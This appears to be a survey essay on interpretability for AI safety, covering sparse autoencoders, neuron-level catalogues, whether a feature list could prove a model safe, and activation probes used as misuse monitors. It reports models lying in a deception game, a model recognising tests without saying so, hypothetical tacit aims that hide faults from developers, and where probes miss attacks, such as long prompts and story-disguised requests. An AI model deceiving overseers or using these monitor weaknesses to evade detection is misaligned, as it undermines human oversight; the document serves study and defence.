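They then train a sparse autoencoder on the recorded activations. Its first half, the encoder, converts an activation x into a list of strengths f₁, f₂, f₃ and so on, one for each dictionary entry and most of them zero. Its second half, the decoder, multiplies each strength fᵢ by that entry's direction dᵢ and adds up the results, plus a constant, to produce a reconstruction x̂. Training adjusts both halves to make the following loss as small as possible, on average over the recorded activations:

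loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ · Σᵢ fᵢ‖dᵢ‖

The first term is the squared reconstruction error, which pushes the autoencoder to keep the information in the activation. On its own, this term would allow thousands of entries to be active at once, and the result would be no easier to read than the original numbers. The second term, the sparsity penalty, increases in proportion to the strength of each active entry, so the autoencoder uses an entry only when doing so reduces the error by more than it adds to the penalty. The number λ sets the weight of the penalty. The penalty multiplies each strength by ‖dᵢ‖, the length of the direction, because otherwise the autoencoder could reduce the penalty by shrinking all the strengths and lengthening the directions to compensate.

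This penalty makes the list less complete, because it leads the autoencoder to understate features and miss weak ones. Suppose an entry of length 1 is present with strength 10, and λ is 2. If the autoencoder assigns it strength f, the loss is (10 − f)² + 2f, which is lowest at f = 9. If the true strength is 1 or less, the loss is lowest at f = 0, so the autoencoder misses the feature.

The penalty is also lower when features are merged. Suppose one feature stands for "starts with S", another stands for the word "short", and their directions are perpendicular. When both are present with strength 1, the penalty is 2λ for two separate entries but only about 1.4λ for a single entry pointing between them. The autoencoder therefore tends to include part of the S direction in the entry for "short", and the S entry then fails to activate on that word. Barez and colleagues say this problem, called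 absorption, makes an entry an unreliable detector of its own concept. Many newer autoencoders drop the penalty and keep only the k largest strengths, which stops the shrinkage, but using one entry instead of two still frees a place among the k.

Each entry is only a direction, so it needs a label. Software collects passages that strongly activate the entry, and a language model describes what they have in common. The software then tests this label by checking whether a language model can use it to identify which of several new passages activate the entry. In the work on Claude 3 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus instead rated how well each passage matched the label, from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (a clean match). Passages that strongly activated an entry for the Golden Gate Bridge matched its label well, but weak activations tended to come from passages about other San Francisco landmarks. The researchers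 had more trouble measuring how reliably an entry activates when its concept is present, which a reviewer needs to know to conclude that a concept is absent.

The last step is to intervene on the model. When the researchers set the Golden Gate Bridge feature to ten times its maximum strength, Claude 3 Sonnet began describing itself as the bridge. This is better evidence than a good label because it shows the feature affects what the model does. Barez and colleagues also recommend deleting the feature to check whether the concept disappears from the model's answers and nothing unrelated changes.

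### Activation that the dictionary does not reconstruct

A dictionary can be incomplete because its entries don't add up to the original activation. Researchers measure this gap by replacing a model's activations with the dictionary's reconstructions of them and checking how much worse the model predicts text. When Cunningham and colleagues did this in 2023 at one layer of Pythia-70M, a model with 70 million parameters, its perplexity rose from 25 to 40. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens a model is choosing between, so the reconstructions had lost a good deal of the information the model uses to predict text.

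Dictionaries have improved since then, but the usual score for them makes losses look small. It compares the damage from replacing the model's activations with the dictionary's reconstruction to the damage from replacing them with zeros. If the zeros left the model guessing evenly among 50,000 tokens, the jump in perplexity from 25 to 40 would count as preserving about 94% of the model's performance, because the score uses the logarithm of perplexity. The dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet left up to 35% of the variance in the middle layer's activations unexplained.

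If the unexplained part consisted of features that a larger dictionary would pick up, developers could close the gap by training larger dictionaries. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) tested this in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, using published autoencoders for two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B. They fitted a linear formula on 150,000 activations to predict each autoencoder's error from the original activation, then evaluated it on 97,000 others. The formula predicted between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error, depending on the autoencoder. Random noise would not be predictable, so the dictionaries were systematically missing whole regions of activation space.

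The part that the formula could not predict is a more worrying obstacle to a complete list. In the middle layers, at a fixed level of sparsity, its size stayed about the same while the dictionaries grew by several orders of magnitude. If that continues, enlarging dictionaries of this kind will never eliminate it. New autoencoders trained on this part alone reconstructed it poorly and produced less interpretable entries. It also worsened the model's predictions in proportion to its size.

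Engels and colleagues shrank this persistent part somewhat by using the output of autoencoders at earlier layers, so it may partly reflect the method rather than the model. The prediction that it will persist is also an extrapolation, but it still casts doubt on whether training a bigger dictionary would make the catalogue complete.

### Concepts that have no entry

Even a perfect reconstruction would not ensure that every concept has its own entry. Claude 3 Sonnet could name all the London boroughs when asked, but researchers found entries for only about 60% of them in their largest dictionary, of 34 million entries. They also found that the dictionary size needed to capture a concept rises roughly in proportion to the concept's rarity. A concept that appears once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with around a billion working entries.

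In the 34-million-entry dictionary, 65% of entries never activated in a sample of 10 million tokens, which left about 12 million live entries. The 4-million-entry dictionary had about 2.7 million, so a dictionary eight times larger produced only about four times as many live entries. The researchers thought it likely that they were orders of magnitude short of a full list, and that finding every feature in every layer would take much more computation than training the model had. That was in 2024, and better training methods have since reduced the number of dead entries. The tendency to miss rare concepts is harder to fix, and the idea of an AI sabotaging its own developers might come up less often in ordinary text than a London borough.

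The borough test works only for concepts that somebody thinks to look for. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and Nanda (2025) detected gaps without first naming the missing concepts. They inserted entries from a large dictionary into a smaller one trained on the same model. Some entries could only replace similar ones already there, but others improved the reconstruction, which means the smaller dictionary had lacked the information they carried. This method can show that a dictionary is incomplete compared with a larger one, but not that the largest one is complete.

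Some concepts may not fit a dictionary in which each entry is a single direction. Engels and colleagues cite earlier work that found circular representations in language models, such as the days of the week arranged in a ring. No single direction captures a ring, so a dictionary has to cover it with several entries, none of which represents the whole concept.

### Dictionaries that disagree

If a model has one true set of features, two careful attempts to list them should agree. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of autoencoders on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random seed that sets the initial weights. They matched entries between the two autoencoders to maximize total similarity, and counted a matched pair as shared if its directions lay within about 45 degrees of each other in both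 the encoder and the decoder. This standard is generous because unrelated directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions are nearly perpendicular.

With two autoencoders trained on Pythia-160M, fewer than half of the 32,768 entries in one had a match in the other. With nine, about 35% of the entries in a typical autoencoder appeared in none of the others. Many of the unmatched entries had good labels. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while the closest entry in the other dictionary responded to characters inside longer words. A reviewer who trained only the second dictionary would not have learned that the first entry could exist.

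Later work measured the same problem in other ways. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 and estimated, for each entry, how often a similar one appeared under a new seed. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) varied the amount of data instead.

| Study | Model | What differed between the dictionaries | Entries with a match |
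|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B | random seed | 30% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia-160M | random seed | 42% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2 | random seed | about 75% on average |
| Ghosh and colleagues | Gemma-2-2B | 5 million tokens of data against 500 million | 2% |
| Ghosh and colleagues | Gemma-2-2B | 50 million tokens of data against 500 million | 29% |

The rows are not strictly comparable, because the GPT-2 study used smaller dictionaries and compared only the decoder directions. Size matters, since Paulo and Belrose found that larger dictionaries agree less, although longer training helps. This is a problem for anyone who wants a complete list, because enlarging the dictionary to capture rare concepts makes a second attempt less likely to produce the same entries. Good reconstruction is also weak evidence that the list has settled. In Ghosh and colleagues'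 results, reconstruction with 5 million tokens was already close to its final quality, but almost none of the entries matched.

Different sets of entries can accurately describe the same activations, which is a fairly benign explanation for the disagreement. Gerasimov and colleagues found that individual unstable entries rarely reappeared, but together they covered nearly the same region of activation space each time. Deleting unstable entries also harmed the reconstruction much less than deleting stable ones, even when the researchers deleted four times as many unstable entries to make up for their being active less often. The labels of unstable entries mostly concerned spelling and punctuation.

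This is reassuring for describing how a model usually behaves, but less so for finding dangerous cognition, which might also be rare and have little effect on average scores. And if the region is real but the grid is arbitrary, no fact determines which entries belong on the list. Leask and colleagues found further evidence that the grid is arbitrary by training a second autoencoder on the entries of the first. Entries often broke down into combinations of entries from a smaller dictionary, as an entry for Einstein might break down into scientist, German and famous. A list could reasonably contain the whole, the parts or both. They conclude that people should choose a dictionary size to suit the task, which is sensible for most purposes, but it means giving up on a unique and complete list.

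Ghosh and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, dictionaries trained on different amounts of data converge on the same entries as the data increases. Two of these conditions are that only one best dictionary exists, ignoring the order of its entries, and that training finds it. The evidence so far gives little reason to believe that current autoencoders meet either condition.

### Good labels on random networks

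All of this assumes that an entry with a convincing label reflects something the model learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They made a second version of each model by replacing the trained weights with random numbers that had the same average and spread, so these versions had learned nothing. Then they trained autoencoders on both versions, labelled 100 entries from each autoencoder and scored the labels.

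In many settings, the random models scored about as well as the trained ones on both labelling and reconstruction. The gap was clearer in the smallest models. Labelling scores fell close to chance only in a control test, where the researchers kept the trained weights but replaced each word with fresh noise. The random models probably scored well because text is already full of patterns, and a random network passes many of them on. If the word "bridge" always produces the same distinctive activation, an autoencoder can give it an entry and a language model can label the entry correctly, whether or not the network does anything with bridges.

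*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) compares such results to a famous brain-scanning study in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon, and the standard analysis of the time found brain activity that seemed to predict social emotions. The comparison is slightly unfair to autoencoders, because the labels on random models often described the input accurately. Heap and colleagues also found a difference between trained and random models that the scores missed. In trained models, entries in later layers responded to a wider range of words, as one would expect of abstract concepts, whereas in random models they still responded to only one or a few words. High labelling scores therefore do not show that a catalogue describes the model's own computation, which has to be tested by intervening on the model.

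### The case for going back to neurons

Researchers turned to dictionaries because neurons seemed unreadable. In a 2023 OpenAI project, only about 1.7% of the neurons examined counted as interpretable, even by the most generous measure. Cammarata, who started that project and now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that the field had misread the evidence. Counting a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles", Cammarata estimates that about 90% of the poles in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main function, about 7% have two related functions, and only 2–4% are not yet understood.

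Cammarata's explanation is that neurons develop new meanings from old ones. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the final neuron might conclude that it responds to unrelated things. Whether such a neuron has one meaning or several is partly a matter of taste, and Cammarata acknowledges that the 90% figure depends on the chosen thresholds and comes from preliminary audits.

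Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that describing a computation takes no more neurons than autoencoder features, and that about 100 neurons were enough to control one of the behaviours they studied. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic in November, looked at what each neuron adds to a model's output as well as what makes it fire. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B added the name "John" both for the author of the fourth Gospel and for the password-cracking program John the Ripper. Its automatic label, based on when it fires, did not mention John. Some neurons therefore appeared to mix unrelated concepts because of how they had been labelled.

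The words "at once" limit that finding, since a neuron could still do different jobs on different occasions. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues at Goodfire, 2026) addressed this by tracing which other neurons each neuron works with. In Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, most neurons had either a single role or one role that accounted for nearly all of their effect. This model is a mixture of experts, which sends each token to a few of its many blocks of neurons. Deleting the weakest 92.2% of the activations in those blocks raised the model's loss (the logarithm of its perplexity) by only 2.9%. On the same scale, the 2023 experiment with Pythia-70M raised the loss by about 15% at one layer.

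These results may make neurons look better than they are, for two reasons. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the deletion test on 23 open models, allowing the same 2.9% rise in loss, and found that larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but more of them. In the Gemma 3 family, the number needed for each token rose from about 14,000 in the smallest model to 286,000 in the largest. The Goodfire test also left out a block that is always switched on. When inneratom-ai included it, the model needed 12% to 18% of its active neurons, depending on how they were chosen, rather than about 8%.

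The second reason concerns the architecture. Herbst, Lee and Wermter (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, found that neurons in mixtures of experts mix fewer concepts than those in ordinary models. This helps interpretability if developers keep using this design, but results from one kind of model may not carry over to the other. inneratom-ai found that much of the apparent reduction in mixing in two mixture-of-experts models came from how the model sorts tokens before they reach the neurons. Cammarata saw little difference between the two kinds of model, so the question remains unsettled. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, points out that nobody outside the leading laboratories knows whether the findings apply to their unpublished architectures.

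### Would neurons make a complete list possible?

A complete list of neurons already exists for the model's MLP layers. The architecture fixes how many neurons there are, so nobody can overlook one, and any two teams will produce the same list. Together the neurons also reproduce the output of their layers exactly. The problems of unexplained activation and disagreement between seeds therefore don't arise for these layers, but the attention heads still need a separate account.

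A catalogue of neurons still misses some concepts, however. Qwen3-32B has 64 layers of 25,600 neurons each, or about 3.3 million poles at two per neuron. If 2–4% of them are not understood, the catalogue has between 65,000 and 130,000 blanks. A concept can also exist as a pattern across many neurons without being represented by any single one. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. Those neurons were generally related to the fact, so a person who knew where to look could read the pattern. Finding every unknown pattern is much harder, because the number of possible combinations is astronomical. Being able to list every part of these layers is a real advance, but the list doesn't include everything the model represents. What a list of everything the model represents would prove about safety is a separate question.

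Labels are also less exact than the neurons they describe, so a label can tell a reader what a neuron is about without being precise enough to replace it. Tigges and colleagues report that a language model given a neuron's description could tell passages that activate it from random text with 95% accuracy. Suppose this means a hit rate of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, and that the neuron fires in one passage in 1,000. Then only about one in 50 of the passages the model flagged in ordinary text would activate the neuron.

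In a stricter test, Tigges and colleagues deleted a neuron and then filled in the activations its description predicted, in the range where it fires strongly. This repaired 73% of the damage that such a replacement could have repaired. The result is impressive for a description in plain English, but the test replaced only one neuron at a time. A catalogue that accounted for a whole model would have to pass the same test with every neuron replaced at once, when errors in one layer would feed into the next.

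No one has measured what share of a leading model's total computation people can now explain, and the available figures differ widely because they measure different things. The most direct figure for a commercial model comes from Anthropic's 2026 work on the J-lens, a tool that estimates which words an internal state makes the model more likely to say. According to a passage Viswanath quotes, the tool can read less than a tenth of the overall activity in Claude's internal processing. The J-lens detects only content that the model could put into words, so other methods may explain some of the rest.

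## Whether a complete catalogue would show that a model is safe

Even with a perfect list of a model's features, a developer would still need an argument from that list to the claim that the model is safe. Since any capable model has to represent deception, Elhage and colleagues proposed showing only that its deception features play no part in certain circuits, for which they gave the placeholders X, Y and Z.

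Consider a model that screens a company's email for fraud and writes a weekly report on its own work. Its deception features should be active when it reads a scam, but they should not affect what it says about itself. To show this, the developer has to identify all the deception features, trace the whole circuit that writes the reports, and establish that the features don't influence it. The catalogue helps with the first task, but the other two are about connections. The influence also can't be exactly zero, because each layer of a transformer adds its results to a running total that every later layer reads. The developer would have to choose a level of influence small enough to ignore and prove that no email could push it higher. But if the report describes a scam that the model caught, the deception features ought to influence it. The developer therefore has to distinguish writing about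 deception from deceiving, and nobody can yet specify that distinction exactly.

### Judging a feature by its label or by its effects

Segerie's 2023 essay *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* rejects enumerative safety mainly because a feature is neither good nor bad in itself. If part of an image model responds to guns, the model may be dangerous, or it may just be good at recognising a dangerous gun. Segerie adds that the worrying properties are high-level abilities, such as hacking or situational awareness (a model's grasp of its own circumstances). Situational awareness probably consists of harmless pieces, such as the date, the place and what the user needs, and removing them would make the product worse.

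One answer is to sort features by what they do. *Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models* (2026) used prompts in which a model could reveal or withhold a secret key. The experimenters turned individual features up or down and found 112 "deception features" that switched the model from one behaviour to the other. This method avoids relying on labels, but it still requires a good definition of the bad effect. The experimenters counted every failure to reveal the key as deceptive, so a feature that made the model ramble could be included.

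Labels alone can be a poor guide to deception. In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) had 38 models play a party game in which a player with a secret role does best by lying about it. All 38 lied at least once. In a Gemma model, features automatically labelled with terms such as "deception and betrayal" mostly stayed inactive during the lies, although one for secrecy activated reliably. Turning features all the way down stopped Llama 3.3 70B from mentioning bananas, but doing the same to deception-labelled features did not stop it from lying.

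DeLeeuw and colleagues also gave a model 149 prompts about insider trading. The features that best separated the runs where it traded from those where it refused had labels such as "quantity fields in structured data" and "trade execution code patterns". These features may reflect only that the model writes out an order when it trades. The experiments were small, with between 2 and 30 games per model, and they call the findings preliminary. Either the labels were wrong or the models lied using other features, and either would mislead a reviewer who searched the list for alarming words.

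A catalogue could also record what each feature influences. Early results in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) suggest that a feature's downstream connections predict whether changing it will steer the model's behaviour. With that information, a reviewer could tell a gun feature that leads to a warning from one that helps aim a weapon. Segerie dismisses the move from features to circuits as the same plan in different terms, which seems too harsh because a circuit does something and can therefore be dangerous in a way that a single feature cannot. But the reviewer would then have to examine combinations of features.

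### Harmless parts in combination

The bank's network paid a stranger only when three features, each harmless on its own, occurred together. The largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet had 34 million entries, which can form a great many combinations. The last column below assumes a computer that checks a billion combinations per second, far faster than any check that involves judgement.

| Features considered together | Number of combinations | Time to check them all |
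|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34 million | a fraction of a second |
| 2 | 580 trillion | about a week |
| 3 | 6.6 × 10²¹ | about 200,000 years |
| 4 | 5.6 × 10²⁸ | about 1.8 trillion years |

Most of these combinations don't matter, because most features have little to do with one another, and the model's weights show which ones interact. If each feature had strong connections to only 100 others, a reviewer would have 3.4 billion connections to examine instead of 580 trillion pairs. Following chains of four connected features would bring the total to 34 trillion, which is a lot but still possible for a computer. However, weak connections can matter when there are enough of them. inneratom-ai found that the largest Gemma 3 model needs 286,000 neurons for each token, and those neurons form about 41 billion pairs.

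Olah hopes that features are organised well enough for people to understand them in groups. In vision models, many features belong to families whose members differ in one respect, such as the angle of the curve they detect, and the connections between families follow the same pattern. Language models seem to have families too, such as "token X in language Y". A family covering 1,000 words in 50 languages would have 50,000 features, but a reader who understood the pattern would need to learn only the 1,000 words and the 50 languages. Olah compares this to a large database, which people can understand because it is structured.

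Grouping features into families is the best available way to handle their number, but it works least well for exceptions. A reviewer who relies on a family's pattern will overlook the one feature that connects to something the others don't. Software could compare every feature with its family's pattern and flag the exceptions, so a catalogue organised by family would be valuable even to a reviewer who distrusted the families.

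The catalogue also leaves out the model's surroundings. In *Deep Deceptiveness*, Soares argues that deceptiveness is not a simple property of thoughts. Whether deceiving its operators would help an AI achieve its goals is a fact about the world, and a general problem-solver is good at discovering and using such facts. It might do so by combining individually harmless methods, such as simplifying a problem or looking at it from another angle. Developers couldn't train these methods away without crippling the AI. Segerie's essay gives the simpler example of a system that looks up a recipe in a book and follows it. A list of the system's parts wouldn't reveal what it will cook. AI agents work a little like this whenever they act on what they read on a web page or in a message from another agent.

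*Thoughts on solving deep deception* also treats deception as a property of what happens in the environment. In reply to an imagined objector, it argues that a deceptive agent still has to do the mental work of deceiving. This is convincing for elaborate schemes, since a plan with twenty steps has to exist somewhere, whether in the activations or in the model's written notes. It is less convincing for simple cases, since a model could mislead people by reporting only the tests that passed, out of habit, without considering what the reader will believe. Even when a model does the mental work, it does so on a particular input, so a monitor is more likely to catch it than a catalogue compiled beforehand.

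### Aims that have no entry

A list of features describes a model completely only if the strong feature hypothesis is true, meaning that everything the model represents is a direction in its activations and each direction has a single meaning that people can understand. There is good evidence that models represent many things as directions, but finding many examples does not show that models represent everything this way.

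Some directions might have a specific function but no meaning that people would recognise. A program that repeats a step ten times needs to keep count, and the count may not correspond to anything in the text it is processing. If a language model kept such a count, researchers who label features by collecting the passages that activate them might find no common theme, in which case the catalogue would list the direction without explaining its function.

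A more serious possibility is that a model acts on something it doesn't represent. The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that a system can have tacit knowledge, which shows in its behaviour but isn't represented anywhere inside it. The chess program AlphaZero may choose a move because the positions that follow it score better on average across thousands of searched continuations, and no part of the network need contain the reason. A bacterium that swims towards food and away from poison pursues its own survival without representing survival. A language model might likewise have hundreds of small habits, such as softening bad news or leaving out doubtful results, which together prevent its developers from learning about its faults. A reviewer would find these habits in the catalogue but not the aim they serve.

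Listing neurons instead of features partly answers this, because the network computes with its neurons whether or not the strong feature hypothesis is true. But the combined effect of several hundred habits is no easier to find in a list of neurons than in a list of features.

Tacit aims are also limited in what they can achieve. A set of fixed habits copes badly with new obstacles, whereas an AI that gets around a new security system presumably represents the system and some way past it. AlphaZero handles unfamiliar positions, but it does this by storing the positions it considers along with their scores, so an observer with access to the search could follow its planning. The objection is therefore strongest for harms that build up gradually, such as a steady bias in what a model reports, and weaker for a deliberate attempt to escape control. It still defeats the argument that a model has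 no harmful goal if the catalogue lists none.

### Rare exceptions and wrong labels

*The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (Hendrycks and Hiscott, AI Frontiers, 2025) argues that explanations leave out what matters most for safety. The weights of a leading model take up terabytes, but people want an explanation short enough to hold in mind. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, developers could probably replace the model with something much smaller. Hendrycks and Hiscott think much of a model's complexity handles cases that no simple rule covers, and that a readable explanation drops these cases, which are often where risks arise.

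Tigges and colleagues report a neuron of this kind, which is about Colorado but has a rare second role involving tornadoes. The label "Colorado" would be right almost every time, but if the second role were dangerous, someone relying on the label would miss it.

A catalogue can be longer than a paragraph, however. At 20 words per entry, 34 million entries come to 680 million words, which would take a person about 23 years of full-time reading. AI systems could divide the work and finish much sooner. They could also test entries instead of trusting the labels. Tigges and colleagues used research agents to describe neurons, and text written from those descriptions made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a sample of 10 billion tokens. A deliberate search like this could find exceptions that ordinary text rarely triggers.

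If careful inspectors mislabel one entry in 1,000, a list of 34 million contains 34,000 wrong labels. How much this matters depends on what the list is for. Suppose a dangerous circuit uses 100 features and the errors are random. There is a 90% chance that all 100 labels are correct and almost no chance that most are wrong, so someone looking for suspicious circuits would still have enough correct labels to notice this one. But a single error would invalidate a proof that relies on every label being right.

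A second inspector whose mistakes were independent of the first's would reduce the 34,000 errors to 34. If the second inspector repeated half of the first's mistakes, 17,000 would remain. Two AI systems trained on similar text might well misread the same strange concept in the same way. Olah also worries about whether to trust an AI that audits other AIs. There may be ways around this, but they could make interpretability likely to fail at the same time as other safety methods. As a compromise, AI could speed up the work while people verify the important parts, but with a list this long, people would probably need AI to identify those parts.

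Hendrycks and Hiscott would rather study high-level properties directly, as meteorologists study weather without tracking molecules. They favour representation engineering, in which researchers look for patterns across many neurons that correspond to properties such as honesty, then strengthen or weaken them. This may be a better way to control a model, but their own objection applies to it too, because a single pattern for honesty is a much shorter summary than a list of features and can also miss exceptions. Olah also warns that people who begin with a high-level concept easily find false support for it. For example, a probe can appear to find a dog-head detector in a layer that contains only detectors for snouts, fur and eyes, because together these predict a dog's head very well.

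*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* defends the attempt to understand networks fully and points to progress in finding circuits that are simpler and rigorously faithful to the model. An explanation can also leave things out safely if it accounts for the omission, as the compact proofs by Gross and colleagues did. The objection is strongest against a catalogue whose readers treat its labels as complete descriptions.

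### What a list can reveal without a proof

A list of features includes things that nobody thought to test for. A reviewer might notice that a customer-service model has a feature for whether its developers are watching, and then investigate what the model uses it for. Most entries that looked alarming would turn out to be harmless. If one entry in 1,000 looked alarming and each of those took ten minutes to check, the review would take about 5,700 hours, or nearly three years of one person's work, which a large developer could afford.

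With a complete catalogue, a missing entry would also be evidence that the model lacks something. This matters when developers try to make a model forget hazardous knowledge. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that most of the methods it tested appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it, and examining neurons helped show how. Only a complete catalogue could support the claim that the knowledge is gone, because a partial one can only reveal that it remains. Even then, the model might retain the knowledge in a form that has no entry of its own.

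A partial list may be nearly as good as a complete one for finding surprises. Suppose a list contains 60% of a model's features, and a hidden problem involves five features, any one of which would alert a reviewer. If features are missing at random, the chance that the list includes at least one of the five is 1 − 0.4⁵, or 99%. But dictionaries tend to miss rare concepts, so five features connected with the same rare behaviour could all be missing together. The chance could then fall to 60% or lower.

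Reviewers can also narrow the search by looking for changes. Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron in models that had received extra training with the same neuron in the original model, and this helped an auditor find hidden behaviours. This method lets an auditor concentrate on the neurons that changed without understanding all the others, but it requires access to the original model. It also can't reveal problems that the original model already had.

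Some methods find surprises without a catalogue. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. During Anthropic's pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the method revealed cases where the model recognised that it was being tested but didn't mention it. The method can describe things that no catalogue has an entry for, because it writes a new description for each activation. Its descriptions can also be wrong, since training rewards them for allowing accurate reconstruction and does not directly reward them for being faithful. The researchers therefore checked the audit findings with independent methods.

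## Detecting dangerous thoughts while a model runs

The usual tool for detecting a dangerous thought as it occurs is a probe, a small classifier that predicts one property from a model's activations. A deception probe outputs a score that rises as the current activations more closely resemble those from examples that someone has labelled deceptive, but it does not explain how the model deceives.

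### Building a monitor

Researchers start with two sets of examples, such as requests for help with a cyberattack and ordinary requests for help with code. They run the model on both sets, record its activations at a middle layer, and train the probe to tell the two apart. The simplest kind, a linear probe, computes

p = σ(w · x + b)

where x is the activation, w is a direction, b is a constant, and σ squashes the result to between 0 and 1. Training adjusts w and b until p is close to 1 on the dangerous examples and close to 0 on the others. The model produces an activation for every token, so the probe also needs a rule for combining many scores into one, such as taking the average.

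The developers then choose a threshold. A low one catches more attacks but raises more false alarms, so the choice depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind made this choice for probes that detect cyberattack requests, counting a false alarm on ordinary traffic as ten times worse than a missed attack. When a score passes the threshold, the system can refuse the request or send it for a closer look.

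Probes take little extra compute because they use activations the model has already computed. The Gemini probes use less than a ten-thousandth of the compute needed to have a language model read every request.

Such a probe, like the bank's monitor for French invoices, doesn't need a proof or a list of features. In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether a list would help. They expected it to, because a probe limited to a few meaningful features should be less likely to rely on coincidental patterns in the training data.

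The task was to recognise harmful intent in a user's prompt from the activations of Gemma 2 9B. The team trained on 4,046 prompts and tested on 3,850 from other sources, which included unfamiliar jailbreaks (wording meant to bypass a model's refusals). Some test prompts only looked harmful, such as a request to repeat an alarming sentence in capitals. The metric was AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Random guessing would give an AUROC of 0.5.

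The linear probe scored above 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts. No single entry from a sparse autoencoder could separate even the training examples. A combination of about 20 entries could, but it did worse than the linear probe on the new prompts. Linear probes trained on the autoencoder's reconstructions also did worse, so the autoencoder had probably lost some of the relevant information. The autoencoder did help the team discover that only the harmless training prompts contained questions, which they fixed before training the linear probe. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* also found that adding autoencoders to simpler methods brought no consistent gain, and that simpler methods could find such flaws in the data too.

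Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, replied that even a perfect dictionary might not make a classifier generalise better, so the experiment is weak evidence about whether dictionaries are complete. Marks also argued that a probe used only as a classifier shouldn't count as interpretability, since nobody learns anything from the direction it finds. This is partly a dispute about words, but it explains how a detector can succeed even when researchers have failed to understand the model. Barez and colleagues caution that finding information in a network does not settle what one may conclude from it. A detector can work even if the model doesn't use the information, as long as the information still accompanies the danger in new situations.

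### Probes in deployed systems

By early 2026, Google had put misuse probes into public versions of Gemini. Fortune (2026) reported in February that Anthropic was deploying probes to flag misuse as Claude generates responses, and that the company could block traffic it identified as malicious. According to Cyber Security News, Anthropic developed six probes for cybersecurity alone alongside Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic has also used a probe to check whether a model recognises that it is being tested. The blog Astral Codex Ten reports that, in tests of Claude Mythos, the probe indicated such recognition between 8% and 17% of the time.

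Kramár and colleagues published error rates for many designs. The table compares a plain linear probe, the improved probe they chose for further experiments, and Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the prompt itself.

| | Linear probe | Improved probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| *False alarms* | | | |
| Ordinary coding requests | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Legitimate security questions | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
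| *Missed attacks* | | | |
| Short prompts | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Very long prompts | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Conversations that turn malicious | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Attacks another AI disguised as stories | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The linear probe fails on long prompts because it averages over every token, so one harmful sentence among hundreds of thousands of harmless ones barely changes the average. The improved probe scores ten tokens at a time and keeps the highest score. Neither probe detects disguised attacks well.

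Google's researchers got their best results by combining a probe with a language model. The probe clears requests with low scores and flags those with high scores, and the language model reads the rest. Sending about 8% of requests to the language model gave fewer errors than using either method alone, although the margins of error were wide. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (November 2026) nevertheless says that probes are still not widely adopted because of problems with accuracy, localisation and the overhead of scoring every token.

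### Why most alarms are false

Suppose 1 interaction in a million is dangerous, and a monitor flags 95% of dangerous interactions and 1% of safe ones. In a million interactions, it will raise about 10,000 false alarms and, on average, 0.95 true ones, so about 1 alarm in 10,500 will be true. If it flagged only 0.01% of safe interactions, about 1 alarm in 106 would be true.

Raising the hit rate barely helps. A monitor that caught every dangerous interaction but still had a 1% false-alarm rate would be right once in 10,000 alarms. Reducing false alarms helps more, as does using the monitor where danger is more common. If 1 interaction in 1,000 were dangerous, as it might be when a developer tests an agent under pressure, the original monitor would be right about once in 11 or 12 alarms.

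Even at the 0.01% false-alarm rate, a service with a billion interactions a day would get 100,000 false alarms a day. At five minutes each, checking them would take about 1,000 people working full time, so a second automatic check has to filter the alarms before people review them. If that check clears 99% of false alarms and keeps 95% of true ones, it reduces a 1% false-alarm rate to 0.01% and lowers the hit rate from 95% to about 90%. This assumes that the two checks make unrelated mistakes. Both the probes and Gemini 2.5 Flash had trouble with legitimate security questions, so a second check may clear fewer false alarms than expected.

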